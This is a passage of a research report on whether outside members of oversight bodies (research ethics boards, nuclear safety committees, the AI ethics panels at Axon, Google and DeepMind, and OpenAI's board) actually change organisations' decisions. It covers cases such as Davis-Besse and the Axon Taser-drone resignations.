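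On this view, adding more such members would achieve little. The National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight* notes that two US bodies recommended that public members make up at least a quarter of each board. A board of fifteen would then need four public members, but it would still not know what to ask of them.

Klitzman's interviews support most of the steps in this argument. Chairs disagreed about whether community members should represent anyone. One board relied on an American Indian representative who turned out to know little about research in Indian communities. But Klitzman observed no meetings and interviewed mainly chairs and administrators, at 34 of the 60 institutions he approached. Only one of the seven ordinary members he recruited was a non-scientist. His study is therefore good evidence that boards are confused about the role, but weaker evidence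 of what members do in it.

Still, a member can ask an important question without a job description. One of Klitzman's interviewees said that a malpractice lawyer had "contributed important things", though he doubted that a lawyer was what the rules meant by a community member. Lay people do seem to see some things differently. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under the federal rules. A lay member who said that the risks seemed higher would be making a point that the scientists might not think of.

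Whether she says it may depend on what she thinks her role is. Tumilty and colleagues describe a comparison between non-scientists on ethics boards and members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers but do not approve studies. The non-scientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their communities. The two groups may already have differed before they joined, but the contrast fits the critics' claim that leaving the role undefined does damage.

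Something similar happens on committees that write clinical guidelines. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection*, an observational study of such committees, describes a patient, Richard, who struggled with the process and rarely spoke. When the health professionals on his committee were split over whether to include self-management strategies in an evidence review, the chair asked Richard, and his argument for including them helped settle the matter. His influence depended on the experts disagreeing and on the chair asking him, and an outsider who depends on such moments will seem to contribute little for most of the year.

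So these members probably do have something to offer, but boards waste most of it, as the critics say. Giving members a written role doesn't fix this by itself. Brigham Young University's *IRB Members* defines the community member's role as giving a non-scientific perspective on proposals, checking that consent forms are clear, and identifying concerns that might affect local people. A member could do all of this without ever questioning whether a study was worth its risks.

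A more practical remedy is to change who presents the protocol. *Best practices to engender more balanced IRB input* recommends pairing a scientist with a non-scientist and having both comment before the general discussion, which obliges the non-scientist to speak. This may have a limited effect, because Lidz and colleagues found that community members assigned as secondary reviewers still said less than other secondary reviewers.

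### Committees that are one-third lay

British committees have far more lay members. Around 2010, England required a third of each committee to be lay, while Finland required two lay members and Canada and the US one each, according to *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*. Committees in the UK's National Health Service have up to 18 members, so as many as six are lay. A committee with six lay members will seldom meet without one, and no lay member has to represent all patients alone.

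The procedure may also help. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, based on observation of NHS committees, describes how two reviewers open the discussion and the chair collects the members' questions. The researcher then comes in to answer them, and the committee deliberates again before it decides. A lay member can therefore get an answer from the person who designed the study, without depending on a colleague's summary.

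However, "lay" in Britain broadly means someone who is not a registered health professional and whose main work is not in research. This is close to the American "non-scientist" and does not require independence from the institution. The larger share of lay members hasn't removed confusion about roles either. Tumilty and colleagues cite a British study in which some members could not clearly say whether they were "lay" or "expert". None of this work compares what British and American boards would require of the same study, so the effect of having more lay members is still unknown.

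### New experiments and closed boards

Tumilty and colleagues published their review in October 2025 but searched for studies in February 2022, so it offers little evidence about recent practice. Newer work has mostly described boards without testing them. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* found that the committee's panels had no lay members. It cites World Health Organization guidance that committees should have enough lay members to meaningfully influence decisions, and that their participation should not be merely symbolic. Such letters record what a committee asked researchers to change, so comparing letters from panels with and without lay members would come much closer to measuring influence than another survey of how members feel.

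A bolder arrangement is a review panel made up of unaffiliated non-scientists. Slides by CARE-Q (2025) describe one such panel, Panel C, whose members work in pairs, practise on one study and then review a real one, with an experienced primary reviewer as their mentor. This lets lay outsiders conduct their own review rather than contribute to someone else's, though the mentor could easily steer them. The slides cover the panel's purpose and training but report no results.

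Commercial boards, which review studies for a fee, are harder to learn about. Many now act as "single IRBs", each reviewing a study for all the hospitals taking part. Klitzman et al., in *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*, asked single IRBs to let researchers observe meetings and interview members. The four largest commercial boards all refused. Altogether, 39 commercial and non-commercial boards refused full participation, and 18 of them gave no reason. The recorded meetings all took place at leading academic medical centres that had agreed to let researchers in, and there is no good reason to assume that outsiders have the same role on boards that refuse access.

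## Do outside members of nuclear safety committees change how plants are run?

Unlike ethics boards, which can refuse to approve a study, most nuclear safety committees can only advise the company that runs the plant. The influence of their outside members therefore depends on what happens when the company disagrees with them.

A nuclear operator checks an important safety decision several times. If engineers want to modify a reactor's cooling system, for example, they write a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the change is safe, and colleagues who did not work on it check the analysis. At an American plant, an on-site committee of managers and specialists then reviews the proposal. A company-level safety review board, which often includes outside experts, meets only a few times a year to examine the most significant proposals and the plant's general record. The national regulator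 also keeps inspectors at the plant and can order it to shut down. This is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Britain.

### What British operators must refer to their committees

Britain's rules about outsiders are more explicit. Licence Condition 13, one of the standard conditions of a nuclear site licence, requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* for the condition, last updated in March 2026, contains its full text and explains how inspectors should apply it.

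The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator. It cannot meet unless five members are present, including an independent one, whereas an American ethics board can lawfully meet without its unaffiliated member. The operator appoints the committee, but ONR can veto any appointment and must approve the committee's terms of reference.

A member is independent only if she gains nothing from the operator except her committee fees, so employees, directors, contractors and consultants do not qualify. A retired employee may join as long as she is not the only independent member. The guide sets no minimum period since she left, whereas the New York Stock Exchange makes a former employee wait three years. Someone from another company in the same corporate group can also count as independent. ONR asks for a suitable balance between internal and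 independent members but does not give a ratio, so a committee with six insiders and one outsider can comply.

The operator is not free to keep awkward subjects off the committee's agenda. It must refer anything that the other licence conditions require it to, as well as any document or safety matter that ONR specifies. ONR expects this to include safety cases and the most safety-significant changes to existing plant. It also wants committees to look at wider matters, such as staff cuts, outsourcing and safety culture. The operator draws up the schedule of what it will refer and when, but is expected to ask the committee's advice on it.

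ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* covers the nuclear safety committee alongside an operator's other sources of internal challenge. Under the inspection guide, the committee has no direct responsibility for assessing or peer-reviewing submissions, so its members judge work that others have already checked, mainly from the papers they receive.

### The duty to report rejected advice

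British committees have no power to approve or block anything. ONR insists on this, and tells inspectors to confirm that the terms of reference don't require the committee to agree to or endorse proposals. The committee can advise the operator to reject a submission, but senior management decides.

If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, even in part, it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. This may allow ONR to intervene before the operator acts. The operator must also send ONR a full record of every meeting within 14 days.

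An example with invented numbers shows how this could give an advisory committee influence. Suppose following the committee's advice would cost the operator £2 million, while rejecting it would cost £6 million in delays and extra work if ONR sided with the committee. If the operator thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that, rejecting the advice has an expected cost of £3 million, so following it is cheaper. If the chance were below one in three, rejecting the advice would be cheaper. The committee's influence in this example comes from the regulator, and it disappears if the operator is confident enough that ONR will take the operator's side.

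Notifications, like dissents, would be a poor measure of influence, because an operator that never rejects advice may have a committee that never gives unwelcome advice.

The duty also depends on what counts as advice. ONR added guidance on this when it revised its guide, *Licence Condition 13* (2024), in July 2024. The current version counts a recommendation as advice if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety, immediately or later, or lead to a breach of the licence conditions. The operator can reject the committee's other points without telling ONR. This spares ONR many reports of trivial disagreements, but it gives an operator a reason to argue that an awkward recommendation does not count as advice.

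A lone outsider cannot trigger the duty, because it applies only to the committee's advice. But ONR expects the chair to acknowledge and record differences of professional opinion, so her objection should reach the regulator in the meeting record within two weeks, even if the other six members disagree. Jiang and colleagues found that dissent on Chinese company boards worked largely by informing regulators, banks and investors. A British nuclear safety committee can inform the regulator without making its disagreement public.

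None of this shows that the committees improve safety. ONR warns that compliance with the condition does not necessarily mean a committee is effective. Its inspectors can attend meetings and read minutes, which should help them tell an active committee from a passive one. But the guide gives no figures on how often advice changes a decision.

### American review boards

American rules stressed independence from the plant more than independence from the company. From the 1970s, a typical plant's technical specifications, which are part of its operating licence, required an on-site committee and a company-level review board, and set out who could serve on each and what it had to review. The industry standard that the NRC endorsed called for a review board of at least five people, with only a minority from the plant's own operating staff. Engineers from company headquarters could fill the other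 seats, so nobody had to come from outside the company.

If the on-site committee disagreed with the plant manager, it typically had to notify a company vice-president and the review board in writing within 24 hours, but the manager still made the decision. Under the British rule, the disagreement would have gone to the regulator rather than to more senior people in the company.

In 1995 the NRC let operators move these requirements from the technical specifications to their quality assurance programmes. An operator needs the NRC's approval to change its technical specifications, but can change its quality assurance programme without approval if the change does not reduce its commitments. Operators kept the boards, and Holtec International describes the one at its Palisades plant in Michigan as a group of senior experts and executives from inside and outside the company who look beyond day-to-day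 management pressures in their reviews.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when it tipped to one side. Next to it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches, where corrosion had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was left to hold in the reactor's pressure, and it held although it was not designed to. Congress's audit office, the GAO (2004), called this the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

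The cause was boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks out, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry crystals do little harm to steel, but in tests a boric acid solution corroded it at about four inches a year.

The signs had been visible for years, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002). Staff found boric acid on the vessel head at the refuelling outages of 1996, 1998 and 2000. Acid particles also clogged the air coolers inside the containment building, which staff cleaned 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. Staff normally replaced the filters on the radiation monitors once a month, but now sometimes had to replace them every day. In 1999 the filters began to collect fine particles of rust, which a laboratory thought probably came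 from a very small steam leak.

Managers had an innocent explanation for the leak. In October 1998 the plant had altered the discharge pipes of some relief valves, and the change released extra steam and acid into the building. The plant reversed the change in May 1999 and the leak shrank. But the leak rate stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute, above its normal level, and staff had to clean the coolers another 11 times before February 2002. Reversing the change had in effect tested the managers' explanation, which accounted for only part of the leak.

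Its efforts to find the rest weakened. During the 2000 outage, cleaning of the vessel head ended after one day, when someone removed the equipment without first consulting the engineer in charge. Some managers knew that deposits remained, and one later said that the schedule had influenced the decision. The plant's engineering staff fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

The company's Nuclear Review Board took up the subject in 2001. It noted that an active leak from the reactor's cooling system was fouling the air coolers, which was correct but which the plant's staff already knew. This is all that the task force's nine findings on the plant's oversight contain about the board. They don't record what managers had told it, whether it asked where the leak was, or what its outside members thought. The board was far from the only reviewer to miss the corrosion, as the task force's findings show:

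| Reviewer | What they noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Safety Engineering Group (employees) | In 1999, that nobody took proper responsibility for the leak procedure and that staff may have misclassified the leak | No apparent improvement; the company disbanded the group in 2000 |
| Quality assurance auditors (employees) | In 2000, "aggressive cleaning" of the vessel head, which they praised | They had relied on a written report and had not seen the head or the videos of it |
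| Nuclear Review Board | In 2001, that an active leak was fouling the coolers | Staff already knew |
| Third-party reviewers | A long history of leaks, and earlier acid damage to a valve | They did not connect the symptoms |
| NRC inspectors and their supervisor | Most of the symptoms, over about three years | Some inspections looked at the leak, but the NRC never assessed the symptoms together |

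### Why the review board did not stop the decline

The board's observation about the coolers did not challenge anyone's decision. It would have been more useful to ask why the plant was still leaking after it had restored the relief valve pipes. The board did not need to know metallurgy to ask this. It only needed to compare the leak rate, the cleaning records and the date of the repair, but it is unclear whether it had them. If it relied on the quality assurance audit, it would have read that the vessel head was clean.

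Managers could also ignore the reviewers who did find problems. At a public meeting with the NRC (2002) that August, the company acknowledged warnings from 1999 that its root-cause analyses were poor and that problems kept recurring, and said that the senior team "didn't do much with that". The safety engineering group had also been critical, although it called the overall response to the leak appropriate. The next major search for the leak was less thorough than the one before. A British operator might not have had to report a rejection in either case, because the duty covers only the safety committee's advice, and managers who agree with a criticism but do nothing have not formally rejected it.

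More independence might not have helped. The NRC was fully independent of the company, had inspectors at the plant and could order a shutdown. Its senior inspector at Davis-Besse learned of the acid on the vessel head in spring 2000, but did not tell his supervisor or follow it up. The NRC's regional office considered the plant a good performer and was busy with plants that seemed worse.

In 2001, after other plants had found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse wanted to wait until its refuelling outage in spring 2002. The task force's working notes, published as NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), record that after seeing videos of the vessel head, three NRC staff voted to shut the plant down and between 10 and 13 voted to let it keep running.

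According to the same notes, the company's written response to the NRC was inaccurate, even though 12 to 16 of its own people had reviewed it. The NRC had no process for verifying what operators told it when they asked to keep running. Some entries in the notes had not yet been checked, but these are consistent with the rest of the account. Adding reviewers does little if they all read the same account and none inspects the equipment. Aghion and Tirole likewise made an uninformed committee's power to refuse conditional on its ability to verify what it is told.

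Outsiders examined the decline more closely after the company discovered the damage. The April 2002 *Root Cause Analysis Report* by FENOC, the plant's operator, lists John B. Martin, a member of the company's review board, as one of two people who assessed management's decisions. Martin presumably knew the company well, but his board's failure to press management was part of what needed explaining. The company also brought in Darrell Eisenhut, a former senior NRC official, to assess the board.

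### Cases in which outsiders changed something

The evidence on nuclear safety committees comes from cases and inspections, with no controlled comparisons between similar plants with and without outside members. Failures are also much better documented than successes, because a corroded reactor leads to an official investigation, while nobody investigates a bad modification that a company dropped because an outside expert questioned it. Davis-Besse therefore shows that such a board can fail, but not how often this happens.

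Even at Davis-Besse, outside pressure changed one decision. The NRC had begun preparing an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001, but then let it run until 16 February on condition that the company examine every nozzle with techniques that can detect cracks inside the metal. These examinations found the cracks, and the repairs exposed the cavity. The plant would have shut down for refuelling that spring anyway, so the NRC advanced the date only slightly. The stricter inspection probably mattered more, because visual checks at three earlier outages had found the acid deposits but not the damage beneath them. The NRC secured these changes by threatening to shut the plant, which a review board could not do.

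The regulator then made much more use of outside reviewers. The NRC examined 20 independent assessments of Davis-Besse by third-party organisations, and in 2009 it was satisfied that the company had corrected its organisational problems. The company had a strong reason to act on the assessments because the NRC was reading them. But the NRC was also inspecting the plant itself and pressing the company on its safety culture, so the assessors' effect can't be separated from the regulator's.

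After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner, General Public Utilities Nuclear, set up a Safety Advisory Board to independently appraise the clean-up, especially the safety of workers and the public. According to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, the board's work led to seven recommendations to the NRC, which treated each as a separate issue. One was to use more realistic assumptions about the radioactive material released in an accident, because the material at Three Mile Island had not behaved as the standard methods predicted.

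The NRC published revised assumptions in 1995 and later allowed existing plants to use them. This change matches a recommendation from the outside board, but researchers had been working on the same problem since the accident, so the NRC might well have made the change anyway. The seven recommendations also concerned regulation in general, so they are not evidence that the board altered the owner's decisions about the clean-up, which was the board's main job.

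The Japanese company TEPCO is a clearer case. In 2012, the year after the accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, it appointed a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee to advise its board. The chair was Dale Klein, a former chairman of the NRC, and the deputy chair was Barbara Judge, who had chaired the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Judge pressed for a group inside the company that would scrutinise safety independently of the managers running the plants. TEPCO set up such an office in 2013 and recruited a British safety specialist to lead it.

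That July, TEPCO admitted that contaminated groundwater was flowing from Fukushima into the sea, after avoiding the admission for weeks. Klein and Judge criticised the company's president in front of the press, and Klein told him that TEPCO did not seem to have a plan. They could not dismiss or overrule him. But TEPCO had chosen them for their international reputations and needed public trust to restart its other reactors, so their criticism harmed the company.

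The new office is good evidence that outsiders changed TEPCO's organisation, though a company in such trouble might have created something similar without them. It is less certain that they changed how it ran its plants. In 2020 an employee at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room, and investigators later found that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order for long periods. Japan's regulator barred TEPCO from operating the plant from 2021 until the end of 2023. By then the company had had an international monitoring committee for more than a decade.

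## Does lending an organisation legitimacy give outsiders any power over it?

Klein and Judge's criticism of TEPCO suggests that outsiders who lend an organisation their good name may gain some power over it. A long line of research in sociology suggests instead that the organisation benefits from their good name and carries on as before.

### Structures adopted for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations create many of their offices, committees and procedures because society expects a well-run organisation to have them. These bring trust, money and protection from criticism, whether or not the work improves. For example, a company may commission an economic analysis to support its plans. Even if nobody reads or believes it, the analysis reassures investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can show that they acted prudently. Endorsements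 by important people are valuable in the same way, so a committee of eminent outsiders fits the theory well.

A structure that really controlled the work could be expensive. If a company's safety committee stopped profitable products, the company would lose a lot of money to keep its good reputation. An organisation can avoid this cost by decoupling, which means leaving practice unchanged behind the new structure. It can do this without anyone lying, by setting vague goals, leaving the work to professionals whom nobody inspects, and avoiding collecting figures that would show whether the arrangement achieves anything. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

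The people who are supposed to check an organisation often take it on trust. Meyer and Rowan include boards of trustees among those who accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because an inspection implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest. An outside member who is too polite to ask questions can therefore help keep up appearances without meaning to.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but what a school has taught its pupils or how many accidents a safety committee has prevented is much harder to tell. Their paper offers illustrations but no data. To test the theory, researchers need a case in which they can see both the structure an organisation announced and what it did afterwards.

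### Share prices rose for plans that companies never carried out

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, found such a case in executive pay. In the 1980s, investors were pressing large American companies to make chief executives more accountable. Many companies announced long-term incentive plans, which promise shares or cash if the company meets its targets over several years. A plan has no effect until the company makes grants under it. Westphal and Zajac followed 408 companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that companies made no grants under 102 of the 197 new plans.

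The table shows how much more the companies' shares returned than expected over the two days ending when each company mailed the announcement to shareholders.

| | Plans carried out | Plans never carried out |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | +1.85% | +2.13% |
| Company said the plan served shareholders' interests | +2.15% | +2.83% |
| Company did not say this | +1.44% | +1.37% |

Investors rewarded the empty plans about as much as the real ones, and the gains lasted at least a year. Companies gained more if they explained that the plan would align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders. The aluminium company Alcoa gave such an explanation in 1988, and pointed out that the committee behind its new pay policy was "composed solely of outside directors". Alcoa was using its outside directors to make the policy more acceptable, although the study did not measure whether mentioning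 them helped.

Announcing a plan also seems to have reduced the pressure for other reforms. Westphal and Zajac's estimates imply that companies that had adopted an empty plan in the previous three years had about 56 percent lower odds of splitting the jobs of chief executive and chair. Their ratio of outside to inside directors also rose less, though this result only just passed a lenient statistical test. Real plans had similar effects, which makes sense if good incentives reduce the need for supervision. But an empty plan provides no incentives, so the companies that adopted one had avoided both incentive pay and closer supervision.

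There is reason for caution because the mailing contained other news about the company, and an earlier study by Gaver, Gaver and Battistel found no significant market reaction to such plans. Companies also usually disclosed any grants in the same mailing, so attentive investors could have noticed that there were none. They may have expected the grants to come later. If so, nobody deceived them about the facts, but they still paid for promises that 102 companies did not keep. Professional investors were no more sceptical, since share prices also rose at companies in which they held large stakes.

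### Boards that only look more independent

*A Matter of Appearances* (Westphal and Graebner, 2010) later applied the same idea to outside directors. It found that when stock analysts rated a company poorly, its leaders tended to make the board look more independent without giving it more control over management. Chief executives also told analysts how closely their boards supervised them. The analysts' later ratings improved, although the boards' control had not increased.

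*Keeping up appearances* (Amble, 2010) describes a study of 1,300 chief executives, directors and analysts. When chief executives tried intensively to persuade analysts, a later upgrade became about 36 percent more likely and a downgrade about 45 percent less likely. Where the chief executive had influence over the nominating committee, it favoured new directors who appeared independent but had social ties to him. When the researchers asked analysts about such ties, they agreed that these could be important but said they didn't focus on them.

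Some companies recruit people who already admire them, and directors chosen for their enthusiasm are unlikely to threaten to resign. In *Hiring Cheerleaders*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy studied stock analysts who joined the boards of companies they had previously covered. They counted as independent directors, but 82 percent of their recommendations had been "buy" or "strong buy", and their record as analysts was poor.

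These findings seem to conflict with Guo and Masulis's evidence that independent majorities made boards more willing to dismiss failing chief executives. The reason may be that listing rules forced independent majorities on the companies Guo and Masulis studied, whereas Westphal and Graebner studied leaders who changed their boards in response to criticism and could often influence who joined. An organisation that voluntarily sets up an outside panel to reassure its critics is more like the companies Westphal and Graebner studied.

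A change made for show can have real effects later. *Symbolic Corporate Governance Politics* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), which discusses shareholder campaigns, suggests that largely symbolic reforms may make managers pay more attention to shareholders or lead to more meaningful reforms. An outsider appointed for her reputation might likewise gain influence once the organisation depends on that reputation.

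### When does the threat to resign work?

The argument that outsiders gain power by lending their names has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The organisation values the outsider's endorsement.
2. She can withdraw it publicly.
3. Losing it would cost the organisation more than following her advice.
4. Therefore the threat of withdrawal constrains what the organisation does.

Outsiders who endorse an organisation have power over it only if it needs the trust of people who care about the endorsement, such as customers, regulators or staff, and would find the endorsement hard to replace. Westphal and Zajac's results show that looking well governed can be worth about 2 percent of a company's share value. But they also suggest that the audience is easily satisfied. People who never checked what the first panel of experts did may not check the second one either, so the organisation can replace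 members who resign.

An outsider can withdraw her endorsement only if she learns about the decision in time and is free to explain publicly why she is leaving. She must also be willing to resign. She would then lose access to information and any influence over later decisions, so she will probably put up with some decisions she dislikes. Her departure must also be noticed, and if she is one of twelve panel members, the organisation can present it as a personal matter.

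The comparison of costs is easy to overlook. Suppose a project is worth C to the organisation, and q is the probability that the outsiders will resign over it. Their endorsement is worth V, a public row would do further damage D, and a replacement panel would restore R. The threat works if

q × (V + D − R) > C.

In an invented example, a project is worth £4 million to an organisation but has a 50 percent chance of making its outside members resign. Their resignation would lose the organisation an endorsement worth £6 million and cause a further £4 million of damage. If the organisation cannot replace them, the expected loss from resignation is £5 million, more than the project is worth, so it drops the project. If a new panel would restore £4 million, the expected loss falls to £3 million and the project goes ahead.

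The formula implies that appointing outsiders exposes an organisation to a new risk, D, because they could resign en masse. But it also implies that they can only stop projects worth less to the organisation than the expected loss, so they are likely to win on minor matters and lose on the projects that management cares about most.

When an external member's threat to resign works, the member stays and the public may never hear of the dispute. Publicised resignations are mostly cases in which the threat failed, so they are poor evidence of how often such threats succeed.

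### Axon and face recognition

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras, and says more than 95 percent of state and local police agencies in the United States use its technology. It used to have an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, who could only advise. The board's first report, in 2019, found face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell it on its cameras "at this time". He called this consistent with the board's recommendation in his full statement, which RedGem reposted.

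Axon might have made the same decision without the board. *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) says that police agencies wanted the technology but that concerns about bias, accuracy and oversight compelled the company to stop. Axon therefore gave up possible sales, which is some evidence that the board influenced it. But a camera that often misidentified people would have been a risky product even without a board.

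The board members who later resigned thought they had made a difference. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media and set up a group to hear from communities about its products. Withdrawing the tool is probably the better evidence of their influence, because Axon reversed something it had already done. But the members were judging their own work, and they acknowledged that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

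Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for six years. In December 2025, up to 50 officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing cameras with it, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The system compares the faces of people near the officer with those of 6,341 people the police have already flagged. Smith told the Associated Press that the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, was concerned that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

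The trial doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 advice, which was about the technology of the time. If the board caused the delay, six years is a substantial delay for a body with no binding vote to have caused. But the board no longer existed by 2025, so it couldn't judge whether the technology was ready.

### Nine resignations over a drone

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering the company's proposed Taser-armed drone. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might avoid the need to fire a gun. The members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a pilot would need.

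On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan for Axon to develop Taser drones that would be stationed in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras around them. The board had never considered this use. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

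Nine of the twelve members announced their resignation on 6 June. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Axon paused the project the same day. Only eight members had voted against the earlier pilot, so at least one of the nine must have supported it. The resignations were therefore about more than whether police should have Taser drones. The members objected to the surveillance in the new plan and to Axon's failure to consult them.

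The members pleaded with Axon before the announcement, but neither their pleas nor the threat of resignation, if Smith recognised one, stopped it. The company changed course only after they resigned, and by then it faced other critics too. The digital rights group EFF (2022), one of whose lawyers had sat on the board, also thanked members of the public who had protested on social media. Losing three-quarters of its ethics board probably contributed to Axon's decision, but nobody can say whether the public protest alone would have been enough.

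The pause was also limited. In April 2023 Axon said it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon was still exploring the Taser drone but had no product for sale. He said interest was highest in "areas of public safety" where the drone could save the lives of officers and the public. The resignations may have helped delay the drone and move it away from schools, but they did not end the project.

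Meanwhile, Axon had replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, announced in September 2022, which advises on a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice-president leads it. The Markup found no reports by the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. If a company can easily set up a new panel on its own terms, it has less reason to fear further resignations.

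The former members could still criticise Axon, and published a report on Taser drones in January 2023. When the Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder, asked other shareholders to vote for ending the project, it cited Axon's failure to consult the board. But the former members no longer knew what Axon was planning. They had regarded this knowledge as one of the main benefits of serving on the board, because it allowed them to warn the public and legislators early.

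### Panels that the company can close

Google's advisory council on AI never got as far as giving advice. Google's head of global affairs announced the council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019 and said it would meet four times that year (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the plan for the first meeting was to spend a whole day testing a face-recognition policy Google had drafted. She says Google wanted people who would be critical and say exactly what they thought.

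The meeting never took place. Mobile World Live reported that Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, left within a week, saying the council was not the "right forum". Google employees petitioned against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that outside advocates also criticised her. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it with a note at the top of the original announcement.

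The council had started to damage Google's reputation, so its members had no valuable endorsement to withdraw. Google's employees influenced the company more than the outsiders did. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, one of the researchers MIT Technology Review asked about the episode, argued that Google should look to its own employees, who had also opposed some of its earlier projects. A company can replace eight advisers more easily than thousands of engineers, and staff who threaten to leave can be very powerful, as OpenAI's board found after it removed the chief executive in 2023. The council never met to discuss the face-recognition policy, so the episode is weak evidence about whether it would have improved that policy.

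From 2016, a panel of independent reviewers could examine DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's sister company DeepMind, and publish their findings. In their 2018 report, they asked how far DeepMind Health could keep its promises if its parent company told it to break them, and recommended making its separation from the parent more secure. That November, DeepMind announced that the team behind its main health product, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients at risk, would move to Google. The reviewers lost their role because the company had set up the panel for a business that would no longer exist in the same form.

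DeepMind ended the panel through a reorganisation, without having to reject the reviewers' advice or remove anyone for being critical. The reviewers could have resigned in protest, but that would have put little pressure on a company that no longer needed the panel.

### Deserved and undeserved legitimacy

Outsiders can make a decision easier to accept without doing anything wrong. Most people cannot check the decisions that affect them, so it is sensible to rely on a body that has done so. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that such structures produce "in no way fraudulent", because it can commit people to making things work. They take no position on whether organisations of this kind serve society well overall.

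One test of whether legitimacy is deserved is whether people would still accept the decision, for the same reasons, if they knew what the outsiders had done. A decision can pass this test even if the outsiders did not influence it. Suppose the outside members of an ethics board examine a drug trial thoroughly, are free to object, find nothing wrong and approve it. Patients then have good reason to trust the trial. A lay member who improves the consent form without ever considering the risks has had some influence, but if patients believe she judged the trial to be safe, part of their trust in her is undeserved.

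The unused pay plans fail this test because shareholders paid for incentives that did not exist. Boards filled with the chief executive's friends also fail, since even the analysts who praised them admitted that friendship could matter. Axon's 2019 decision passes because its ethics board published its advice and Axon followed it, so anyone could compare the two. Outsiders could not make the same comparison for the council that replaced the ethics board, as long as the council's advice stayed private.

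A public resignation can remove undeserved legitimacy even if it doesn't change the decision. If the nine members had stayed on Axon's ethics board, people might reasonably have assumed that the board approved of Taser drones in schools. That assumption was no longer reasonable after they resigned on 6 June 2022.

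## Have outside members changed what OpenAI releases?

OpenAI's outside directors have always had more formal power than the advisers at Axon or Google. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the for-profit business that OpenAI later created to raise money. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and did so in November 2023.

### The dismissal that lasted four days

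Three of the board's six members were insiders: the chief executive Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher whom OpenAI (2021) had appointed for her expertise in AI policy. On 17 November the three outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The outsiders held only half the seats, so they needed Sutskever's vote.

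Altman returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees, eventually including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

The directors had formal authority over Altman, but the staff and investors controlled what OpenAI would be worth without him. If the employees had left, they would have built the same models at Microsoft, and the board would have governed an almost empty company. That gave even a director who cared only about safety a reason to give in.

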